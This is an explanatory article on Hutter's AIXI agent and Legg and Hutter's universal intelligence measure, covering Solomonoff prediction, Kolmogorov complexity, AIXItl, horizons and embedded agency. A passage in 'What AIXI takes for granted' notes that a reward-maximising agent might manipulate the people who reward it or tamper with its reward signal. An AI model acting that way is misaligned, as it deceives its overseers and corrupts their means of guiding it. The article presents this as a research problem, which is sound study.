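# Universal intelligence and AIXI: what Hutter's measure captures and what it assumes about goals

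## Background: agents, rewards and simple programs

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how intelligent an agent is, where an agent is anything that receives signals and acts on them, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed it in the 2000s from AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter first described in 2000. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, given that its environment could be any that a computer program can simulate. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it has the highest possible score on the measure.

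In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't specify whether the goals are those the agent already has or those the tester has in mind. Legg and Hutter's measure counts reward, a number that the agent receives from the environment at each step. Much of the later argument about the measure concerns agents that don't care about reward.

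### The loop of action and reward

In this theory, an agent sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward, and this exchange repeats without end. The observation and reward from one step are together called a *percept*.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a guessing game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing if it is wrong. The next round then begins with two new coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is one dollar or nothing.

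The *history* is the whole sequence of actions and percepts up to a given moment. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from that history. One policy is to guess whichever number has come up most often. A policy can also ignore the history, as "always guess 1" does. Policies may involve chance, so in general a policy gives a probability for each possible action. Similarly, the environment gives a probability for each possible percept, depending on the history and the latest action. If the coins are fair and the player guesses 2, the environment returns two heads and a dollar with probability 1/4, one head and no dollar with probability 1/2, and no heads and no dollar with probability 1/4. These definitions leave open how the agent and the environment work inside, so a policy could come from a learning algorithm, a giant look-up table or a human pressing buttons.

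With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which earns an average of 50 cents a round, compared with 25 cents for guessing 0 or 2. Now suppose each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads then come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so a player who keeps guessing 1 earns half as much on average as one who switches to 2. Nobody tells the player about the bias, so a good policy has to infer it from the history.

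Comparing policies requires a single number for each. This number is the policy's *value*, V, the total reward it is expected to earn in one environment, averaged over all the histories that the policy and environment could produce together. In a game that never ends, the total is usually infinite, and any way of making it finite involves a choice between early and late reward. Legg and Hutter give the example of one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every step, and another that spends 80 steps exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every step after that. After 100 steps, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at step 640 and stays ahead from then on.

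The standard remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γ to the power of i, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing the total by the sum of these factors puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. The steady agent then has a value of 0.9 whatever γ is, but the explorer has a value of about 0.21 when γ is 0.95 and about 0.94 when γ is 0.999, so the choice of γ determines which agent is better.

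Legg and Hutter wanted one definition of intelligence, without a dial of this kind, and they moved the burden to the environments. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value is then simply

V = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where r₁ is the reward in the first step, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. The coin game qualifies if the prizes shrink, say to half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. With fair coins the policy of always guessing 1 then has a value of 1/2, and always guessing 2 has a value of 1/4. The preference between sooner and later has not gone away, of course. Each environment now carries its own.

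### Whose goal the reward stands for

Legg and Hutter use reward to give the agent a goal. They grant that an agent without an objective could perhaps be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences. A designer could build a goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one goal, and a tester could not set it a new task. The tester could instead explain the task in words, which works for people but not for dogs and cats. Animal psychologists get round this difficulty by rewarding the behaviour they want with food and letting the animal work out what to do. Legg and Hutter adopt this method. The agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, so that "in a sense its goal is fixed", but what earns reward differs between environments.

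They also inherit a known weakness of the method. An animal may score badly because it failed to solve the task, because it failed to find out what the task was, or because it was not hungry, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

That third case calls for a distinction between an agent's assigned goal and its own goal. Somebody outside the agent sets an *assigned goal* by arranging what the environment rewards. An agent's *own goal* is one that it already has, whatever reward it receives. An own goal is usually written as a *utility function*, a rule that gives a number to each whole history or outcome, with higher numbers for the ones the agent prefers. "Add up all the rewards" is one such rule, but many others don't use the rewards. For example, a player of the coin game might have a utility function that gives 1 to any history in which every guess was 2, and 0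 to all the rest. This player always guesses 2 and achieves its goal completely, but its value in the shrinking game is 1/4, half the highest possible value. A second player might want the money but have a fixed, false belief that two heads are the most likely result. The two players follow the same policy, so any measure that scores policies must give them the same score.

Reward could be treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) point out that a universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and in humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as with the pain of touching something hot. That would be a reason to make reward part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum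 at every step, which would make the framework meaningless. They compare this to taking drugs that interfere with pleasure and pain. They write that the most accurate picture would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment. For simplicity, they include the goal system in the environment.

Treating the goal system as part of the environment is convenient, and reasonable if the aim is to set tests. But it means that the value V can measure success only at goals assigned to the agent.

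### Measuring simplicity in bits

An agent does not know which environment it faces, and any finite history is compatible with infinitely many. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with a typical intelligence-test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10, on the rule that the k-th number is 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and 58 for the fifth. The polynomial is 2k plus an extra term, 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), that is zero for the first four values of k. Changing the factor in front of the extra term can make the series continue with any number, so the data alone give no reason to prefer 10.

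Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, favours 10. Intelligence tests mark 10 as the correct answer, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that using the razor well is part of what people mean by intelligence. Expressing the principle as a formula requires a measure of simplicity, and a natural choice is the length of a hypothesis's description. A thousand 9s in a row have a very short description, whereas a thousand random digits have none shorter than the digits themselves. The length depends on the language used, but the theory of computation offers a way to specify that language.

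A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input includes a description of that machine. The input is a string of bits that can be treated as a program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine produce x. The chosen machine, called the *reference machine*, is in effect the programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, since a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string.

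The definition extends to environments. An environment is *computable* if some program can calculate its probabilities, and its K is the length of the shortest such program. A random environment can therefore be computable and have a low K. A record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a high K, but the environment that produces the tosses has a low one, because its program only has to calculate the odds.

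Does the choice of reference machine matter? The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. Suppose that K is the complexity on one universal machine and K′ the complexity on another. Because the second machine is universal, there is some program, an interpreter, that makes it imitate the first. Put the interpreter in front of any program for the first machine, and the second machine produces the same output. Hence

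K′(x) ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every x. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, then a string with a complexity of a million bits on the first machine has at most 1,001,000 on the second. For a string with a complexity of 20 bits the theorem promises next to nothing.

The constant can also be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, acknowledge that for any string there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1 bit, because a designer can hard-code the string into the machine. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance and assume that the reference machine is "natural", meaning roughly that it has a short interpreter on some machine that everybody accepts. They also admit that no such machine exists yet, and that using this test to pick the most natural one would be circular.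 After 2015, researchers disputed how much this harms the intelligence measure.

### Solomonoff's method of prediction

The American Ray Solomonoff was the first to reach the idea of Kolmogorov complexity, which is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, count Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin as its second and third inventors. The idea was a by-product of Solomonoff's search for a general method of induction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated nearly every problem of induction as one of extending a long sequence of symbols. He proposed giving each sequence, before seeing any data, a probability that depends on the lengths of the programs that produce it on a universal Turing machine.

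The method starts with every program for the reference machine and discards those whose output disagrees with the data so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so every extra bit halves the weight. It then divides the weights by their total and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote.

Suppose only two programs fit the series 2, 4, 6, 8. One is 3 bits long and gives 10 as the next number, and the other is 5 bits long and gives 58. (Real programs for these rules would be longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which add up to 5/32. Dividing each weight by that total gives a probability of 0.8 for 10 and 0.2 for 58. If the next number is 58, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight. The odds depend only on the difference in length. A difference of 2 bits makes them 4 to 1, and a difference of 20 bits would make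 them about a million to 1.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the halving from an assumption of indifference. If a fair coin chose each bit, all 32 strings of five bits would be equally likely. Four of them begin with the 3-bit program, because the program is complete after three bits and the last two can be anything. Only one string is the 5-bit program, and this four-to-one ratio again gives 0.8 and 0.2. On this view, a preference for short programs follows from treating all strings equally. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification of Occam's razor, and as a way to reconcile it with Epicurus's principle that one should keep every theory that fits the facts. The derivation assumes a particular reference machine, which determines which programs are short.

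The same idea applied to environments gives the *universal prior*, which assigns an environment of complexity K the weight 2^−K before any data come in. The weights have to fall off because there are infinitely many computable environments, and equal weights could not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter's measure uses these weights to combine an agent's values in different environments into one score.

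When hypotheses involve chance, the data seldom rule one out altogether. Instead, one multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the coin game, if the hypothesis "fair coins" takes 3 bits and "each coin lands heads eight times in ten" takes 5 bits, the starting weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the first toss shows two heads, which has probability 0.25 under the fair hypothesis and 0.64 under the biased one. The weights become about 0.61 and 0.39. One head is still the best guess for the next round, at 43% against 40% for two. If the second toss also shows two heads, the weights become 0.38 and 0.62, and the best guess changes to two heads.

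This method has a strong guarantee, though it does not appear in the 1964 paper, which offered few rigorous results. The guarantee applies when a program generates an infinite sequence without any chance. At each step, the method's shortfall is one minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Rathmanner and Hutter show that these shortfalls add up to at most 0.69K, where K is the complexity of the sequence in bits. If K is 100, the total is at most about 69, so the predictions must eventually become almost perfect. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences that involve chance. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and lead to almost the same predictions.

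However, no program can carry out the method exactly. Finding which programs fit the data would require running them all, but some run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general test can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can only approach the right weights from below, with no way to determine how close it has come. The method also only predicts. Prediction is enough in the coin game, because the guesses don't affect the coins and the most likely result is always the best guess. But a chess player's moves change the position, and a good forecast alone doesn't determine which move to play.

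## 2000–2005: AIXI, the agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments

In decision theory, an agent that knows the probabilities of its environment calculates the expected total reward of every policy and follows the best one. Someone learning to drive can't apply this rule because they don't know the probabilities. AIXI keeps the rule and replaces the missing probabilities with Solomonoff's weighting of programs. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and treated it at book length in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* in 2005. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the universal prior.

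Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that an agent's designer usually knows neither the environment nor the utility function in advance. AIXI learns both together. Its rewards come from the environment, so a program that describes the environment also describes what earns reward.

### The equation

Number the steps from 1 to m, where m is the last step whose reward counts. The number of steps from now to m is the agent's *horizon*. At step k, AIXI chooses the action

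aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q).

Here a stands for an action, x for a percept, r for the reward in that percept, and q for a program that is ℓ(q) bits long. The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over, and argmax means "the action that gives the maximum". The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

The innermost sum covers every program q that turns the actions a₁ to aₘ into the percepts x₁ to xₘ. The first k−1 of these actions and percepts have already happened, and the rest are one imagined continuation. As in Solomonoff's method, each program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length. The sum is proportional to the probability of the imagined percepts, given the history and the imagined actions. Solomonoff's method would divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history, but AIXI can skip this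 step because it changes every action's score by the same factor.

Each q is deterministic, but this does not exclude chance. A random environment behaves exactly like a deterministic one chosen at random, with the results of all the coin tosses written into the program beforehand.

The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward in the imagined continuation. Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and nothing otherwise. If it maximised only the next reward, nearly all its moves would look equally good. Hutter notes that it would still play very badly with finer rewards that depended on the pieces left on the board.

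The alternating maxima and sums work backwards from the last step. For every history that could lead up to step m, and every action available there, the formula averages the total reward over the percepts that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. It keeps the action with the highest average for each history, which gives a number for every situation the agent could be in just before step m. It then averages those numbers over the percepts of step m−1, keeps the best action there, and continues back to step k. Computer scientists call this procedure *expectimax*. The number of possible continuations grows quickly, and with two actions and two percepts, ten steps have more than a million.

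### Why AIXI explores

Suppose two programs, 3 and 5 bits long, fit the history, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can take action A or action B. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. Action B gives 0.3 if the first program is right and 1 if the second is, so the agent also learns from B's reward which program is right.

With one step left, A is worth 0.5. B is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, so AIXI chooses A.

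With two steps left, starting with A shows nothing about which program is right. The last step is then the same problem as before, and the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00. Starting with B sacrifices 0.06 on average, but the agent can then choose its last action knowing which program is right. It takes A for 0.5 if the first program is right, and B again for 1 if the second is. The total is

0.44 + (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.04,

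so AIXI starts with B.

The advantage comes from the order of the maxima and sums, which lets the second action depend on the first percept. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would expect 1.00 from A twice, 0.94 from one of each and 0.88 from B twice, so it would never try B. Designers of learning algorithms often add a bonus for unfamiliar actions to make their agents explore. AIXI needs no such bonus because its calculation of expected reward already includes the benefit of exploring.

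How much AIXI explores depends on the horizon and on the weights. If the second program were one bit longer, its probability would fall from 1/5 to 1/9. Starting with B would then give an expected reward of about 0.93 over two steps and 1.49 over three, slightly less than choosing A. AIXI would start with B only if it had at least four steps left. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can determine whether AIXI ever tries an action.

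An agent can also learn from observations, which can carry much more information than rewards. Hutter considers a teacher who wants an agent to learn a rule connecting questions to answers. If the teacher only says "right" or "wrong", each reward carries at most one bit, so an agent needs at least 1,000 steps, and usually far more, to learn a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe. If the observations include solved examples, short programs that predict these observations will already contain the rule. The rewards then only have to show that the agent should apply it, which takes a few bits. Hutter argues that AIXI would learn this way although nobody designed it to. His argument is informal, but it shows that an agent given a goal through reward does not have to learn that goal from reward alone.

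### What Hutter proved

Hutter expects AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no program could solve problems or learn significantly faster, counting steps of interaction and ignoring computing time. This is his main claim about AIXI, but he did not prove it, and the results he did prove are narrower.

One of them concerns prediction. In any computable environment, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next percept converge to the true ones, much as in Solomonoff's method, but only for the actions AIXI takes. In the example above, an agent that always chose A would predict its reward of 0.5 perfectly and never learn the reward for B. Hutter recognised that choosing well also requires good predictions about the actions not taken, which convergence along the actual history does not provide.

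Hutter also gave two small examples of why no agent could have guarantees as strong as those for prediction. In HeavenHell, the agent's first action, either 0 or 1, determines all its rewards. In one environment, 0 leads to a reward of 1 at every step and 1 leads to no reward ever, and in the other the effects are reversed. Whichever action an agent takes first, it gets no reward in one of the two environments, and it has no history from which to work out which one it is in. An agent that tosses a coin loses half the reward, on average, in both.

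The other example has N possible actions, and only one of them ever yields a reward. An agent can do no better than try them one after another, so in the worst case it fails N−1 times. If it takes 20 bits to single out the right action, N is about a million. By contrast, the total shortfall of Solomonoff's method on a sequence of 20-bit complexity is at most about 14.

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter therefore turned to weaker kinds of optimality. For any class of environments, each with a positive weight, he studied the policy that maximises the weighted sum of its values in those environments. AIXI is this policy when the class contains all computable environments and the weights come from the universal prior.

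This policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted sum, but this policy has the highest by definition. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be optimal, and work from 2015 onward showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments.

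Hutter also proved a version of Pareto optimality that takes account of the size of gains and losses. A rival's weighted gains over AIXI can't exceed its weighted losses. If a rival does worse in just one environment, by 0.01, it can gain at most 0.08 in an environment 3 bits more complex, or 0.00125 in one 3 bits simpler. This result is more informative than plain Pareto optimality, but it measures gains and losses with the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions, so someone who preferred other weights would have no reason to accept these trade-offs.

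The remaining result is about long lifetimes. A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every one of them as the lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then the policy that maximises the weighted sum over the class is too. His proof compares how far each policy falls below the best possible value. In any one environment, the maximising policy's shortfall is at most the other policy's weighted average shortfall over the class, divided by that environment's weight. If the weighted average shrinks to zero, the maximising policy's shortfall therefore does too. This may take a long time, because under the universal prior an environment of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

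The theorem applies to many familiar problems, including repeated games and *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, and the agent can always get back to any situation, so no mistake is permanent. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI is self-optimising, because the class of all computable environments includes both halves of HeavenHell and so has no self-optimising policy.

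### Ranking policies by expected reward

The same weighted expected reward can be used to compare agents. Hutter calls a policy p at least as intelligent as a policy p′ if, after every possible history, p has at least as much expected reward still to come under the universal prior. This includes histories that p itself would not have produced, where its expected reward is calculated as if it took over at that point. Hutter calls this the *intelligence order relation*.

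AIXI ranks highest by definition, because it chooses its actions to maximise the quantity that the relation compares. Hutter says he firmly believes that the relation captures the intuitive meaning of intelligence. He grants that its reliability has not been proved, and that a proof would establish his main claim about AIXI.

The relation is also too strict to rank many pairs of policies. For example, one chess player may open brilliantly but play badly after losing a queen, while another opens badly but defends well. Each does better than the other after some histories, so neither counts as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's later measure uses the same weighted expected reward but calculates it only from the start of the interaction. This gives every policy a single number, and AIXI has the highest.

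*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter and Legg among its authors, places AIXI at the upper end of a continuum of intelligence, a point that real systems can approach but not reach. It adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would be with a language model's architecture and training method, or between a trained model and an AIXI that had received the same training data. A specialised system might do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but the report claims that AIXI must eventually win as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks.

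### AIXItl, a version with limits on time and length

AIXI, like Solomonoff's method, is incomputable because it needs the total weight of all programs that fit the data. A computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but it could never determine whether the series had settled. Hutter adds that the series would converge extremely slowly.

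Hutter saw little use in making AIXI computable by admitting only short, fast programs as descriptions of the environment and then evaluating the equation by brute force. This would guarantee only that the agent is as good as other agents that search by brute force, and a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

Hutter's alternative, AIXItl, searches through policies. It considers every program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t units of computing time per step. At each step, each program must output an action and an estimate of the total reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

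If AIXItl simply followed the program with the highest reward estimate, a program that always printed an enormous number would choose every action. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if there is a proof, within a chosen maximum length, that its estimates never exceed its true expected reward under the universal prior. It finds these proofs before the first step by generating every string of the permitted length and checking which ones are valid. The true expected reward is incomputable, but a computer can approach it from below, so it is possible to prove that an estimate is not too high. A program that always estimates zero passes the test easily but almost never chooses an action, because its estimate is rarely the highest.

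Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program that satisfies the limits and has such a proof. The version of the order relation he uses here compares the programs' estimates, not their true expected rewards. AIXItl's computing time per step is proportional to 2^l × t, which is about 10³⁰ times t if l is only 100 bits. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

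The theorem also leaves out some good agents. A program might act very well but have no way of proving a high estimate, and AIXItl would then not select it. Programs also have to take over from each other at any step, which is awkward if they have different plans. Hutter gives the example of continuing another player's chess game, and suggests that changing players is safest between games. Later practical approximations restrict the environments an agent considers instead of searching through all proofs.

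### What AIXI takes for granted

Hutter describes AIXI as assuming only that its environment is computable. This is a mild assumption about physics if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. It is more restrictive when the environment contains other agents. AIXI is incomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally not included in the first one's set of possible environments.

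The agent also needs a horizon, which Hutter admits is the one significant arbitrary choice in the model. A fixed lifetime works if somebody knows how long the agent will run. Discounting future rewards by a constant factor per step removes the need for a last step, but the factor sets a time scale. The horizon can also grow with the agent's age. Hutter observes that people of age k usually don't plan for more than about the next k years.

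Using an infinite horizon to avoid choosing a finite one can lead to absurd behaviour. Suppose an agent earns reward only on holidays, and working for k days in a row entitles it to k² days off. With a lifetime of 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. Repeatedly working for two days and taking four off would give it a holiday on only about two thirds of the days. The longer the lifetime, the longer the best plan delays the holiday, and in the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing. This happens even if the agent knows the environment perfectly, so the cause is the goal of maximising total undiscounted reward over an unlimited future. Hutter was not sure whether any sufficiently long horizon would do or whether the choice of horizon would turn out to be a central problem.

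AIXI receives its reward as part of each percept. Hutter's reason for this is that people will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. He starts from the broader idea that nearly every known aspect of intelligence amounts to maximising some utility function, but AIXI's utility function is always the sum of its rewards. A designer can give it any goal that a reward signal can express, but no others. Hutter foresaw that such an agent might manipulate the people who reward it or interfere with the signal, a problem that later work examined in detail.

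The last assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment. Hutter models the two as Turing machines that exchange actions and percepts on two shared tapes. Each also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor change. So nothing in the environment can damage AIXI's memory or slow down its calculations, and AIXI never considers that anything might. The nearest thing to death it can represent is an environment in which the reward drops to zero and stays there. Hutter discusses a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops, too late to learn that it should have recharged. He concludes that a robot in the real world can't start from nothing, as AIXI does, and needs some built-in ability to survive.

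### Agents inside their environment

A person's brain is made of the same matter as the rest of the world, and other people can predict, copy or injure it. Researchers call the problem of describing agents that are part of their environment *embedded agency*. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, work on this problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents form hypotheses about whole universes, each containing both the environment and the agent. These agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, whereas AIXI predicts only its percepts and treats its future actions as choices still to be made.

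This matters when an agent meets others like itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the other player cooperates with some fixed probability c, defecting earns 1 + 4c on average and cooperating earns 3c, so defecting is always better. But if the other player is an exact copy, an agent that predicts itself and its copy together will expect the copy to do whatever it does, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

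That reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory*, which Meulemans and colleagues call the more orthodox view, considers only what the action causes. It recommends defecting, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The mathematics shows that expecting similar agents to act alike needs no special assumption, though it doesn't settle the old dispute between the two theories. The universal prior gives more weight to a universe with two copies of a complicated agent than to one with two unrelated agents of the same size, because the copies share a program that has to appear only once, which makes the description shorter.

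These predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*, and it is hard to satisfy when each agent's behaviour depends on its predictions of the others. One line of research, to which Cole Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues contributed in 2025, enlarges AIXI's set of hypotheses with a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device, and gives random answers where a definite one would lead to a contradiction. It allows AIXI-like agents to consider environments that contain other agents of the same kind. Meulemans and colleagues extend the construction to agents that also predict themselves. They prove that agents whose hypotheses contain a grain of truth converge to a state in which each one's policy is close to the best response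 to its own beliefs about the universe, itself included. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes, so agents that predict well may still choose badly. The agents are also still reinforcement learners, so they maximise reward even though they are now part of the world they model.

A different approach treats the agent as part of its world, so the environment is always larger than the agent. In AIXI, by contrast, both are unlimited. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed an embedded version of AIXI in 2012, but Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues note in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) that this earlier work did not consider learning with limited capacity. They describe an agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, such as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which simple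 rules can carry out any computation.

Lewandowski and colleagues also change the objective. Their agent may receive a reward from outside but doesn't need one. It maximises *interactivity*, which is high when its future behaviour is complex yet predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning can't sustain high interactivity, because behaviour it already predicts perfectly no longer adds to it. In their experiments, deep nonlinear neural networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. Such an agent can pursue its objective well or badly, but neither AIXI's equation nor the order relation measures its success unless the environment happens to reward it.

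## 2005–2007: the universal intelligence measure and what it captures

Hutter's order relation compares agents in pairs but leaves many pairs unranked. It also came out of the theory of AIXI, so a sceptic could fairly ask how it relates to intelligence in the ordinary sense. Legg and Hutter therefore began by collecting definitions of intelligence, which they condensed into one sentence and then translated into a formula.

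### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are little help, such as the psychologist Lewis Terman's definition of intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which leaves abstract thinking undefined. But three features recur: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments.

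Together these features give the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter (2005) had already published it in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, with "general ability" in place of "ability".

The definition doesn't mention learning, reasoning or planning, although a statement signed by 52 experts includes all three. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. An agent that couldn't plan would fail in many environments, so the definition covers planning implicitly. It also applies to machines that succeed through capacities humans don't have.

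The definitions differ in how they treat time. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence the capacity to acquire capacity, which would make a child who learns quickly more intelligent than a knowledgeable adult. Legg and Hutter reply that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience, while an agent that solves it eventually may just have patiently tried a vast number of answers until one worked. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

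The definitions also disagree about whose goals count. Robert Sternberg defines "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain, whether that is getting good grades or being a basketball player. Howard Gardner defines an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products that a culture values. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition fits both, but their formula uses reward, so it measures success only at assigned goals.

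### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where Υ is the Greek capital upsilon and the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. To score a policy, one takes the total reward it is expected to earn in each environment, multiplies it by that environment's weight under the universal prior, and adds up the results. The weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

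An IQ score places a person within a population whose average is 100 by definition. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale because the population of machines keeps changing, and some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others.

Legg and Hutter also point out that the sum equals the policy's value in a single environment, a mixture in which each environment is picked at random with probability equal to its weight. If AIXI too considers only environments with limited total reward and drops its horizon, it maximises expected reward in this same mixture and so has the highest Υ by construction.

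### Why computable environments with limited reward

There are uncountably many possible probability rules for an environment, and most have no finite description. Nobody could use such a rule to test an agent on a computer, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only computable environments.

Legg and Hutter think that limiting the measure to computable environments excludes very little of the real world. Quantum theory and chaotic systems can be extremely hard to compute, but no known physical law is incomputable in principle. If physicists found an exception, Legg and Hutter would expect a new model of computation to follow, and a new version of the measure could use it. The existing version would still be a good guide wherever a computable approximation to physics was accurate.

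The measure limits total reward instead of using a discount factor γ. Discounting gives an agent an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so with γ at 0.95 it has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Any fixed γ would exclude some tasks from the measure, because for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

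The measure limits the total reward in each environment, but each environment has its own schedule for giving it. The sum includes environments that might give half their total reward in the first step and others that give none until step 5,000. A policy loses reward in the slow environments if it only does well early, and in the fast ones if it takes too long to learn. This avoids choosing a single time scale, but reward schedules with shorter programs get more weight, so the measure isn't neutral between time scales.

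### Why complexity and not difficulty

Bruce Edmonds objected that the "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods do equally well on average when all problems have equal weight, because every gain on one problem comes with a loss on another. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ, which gives simple environments more weight.

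Legg and Hutter choose the universal prior because they want the score to reward agents that use Occam's razor, even where it leads to failure. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for "yes" and loses it for "no". After twelve notes, an intelligent player would say "yes" again, not knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive by luck.

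The weights make this kind of luck count for little. Suppose that the rule about the gun adds 10 bits to the program. The deadly game then has 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary game. Compare a player who always says "yes" with one who says "no" to the thirteenth note only. In the ordinary game the cautious player ends up with $190 instead of $200. In the deadly game the cautious player gets $190, and the other gets $120 before being shot. The cautious player's advantage of $70 in the deadly game has the same weight as about 7 cents in the ordinary game, far less than the $10 lost there. (The measure treats death as the end of reward and nothing worse.)

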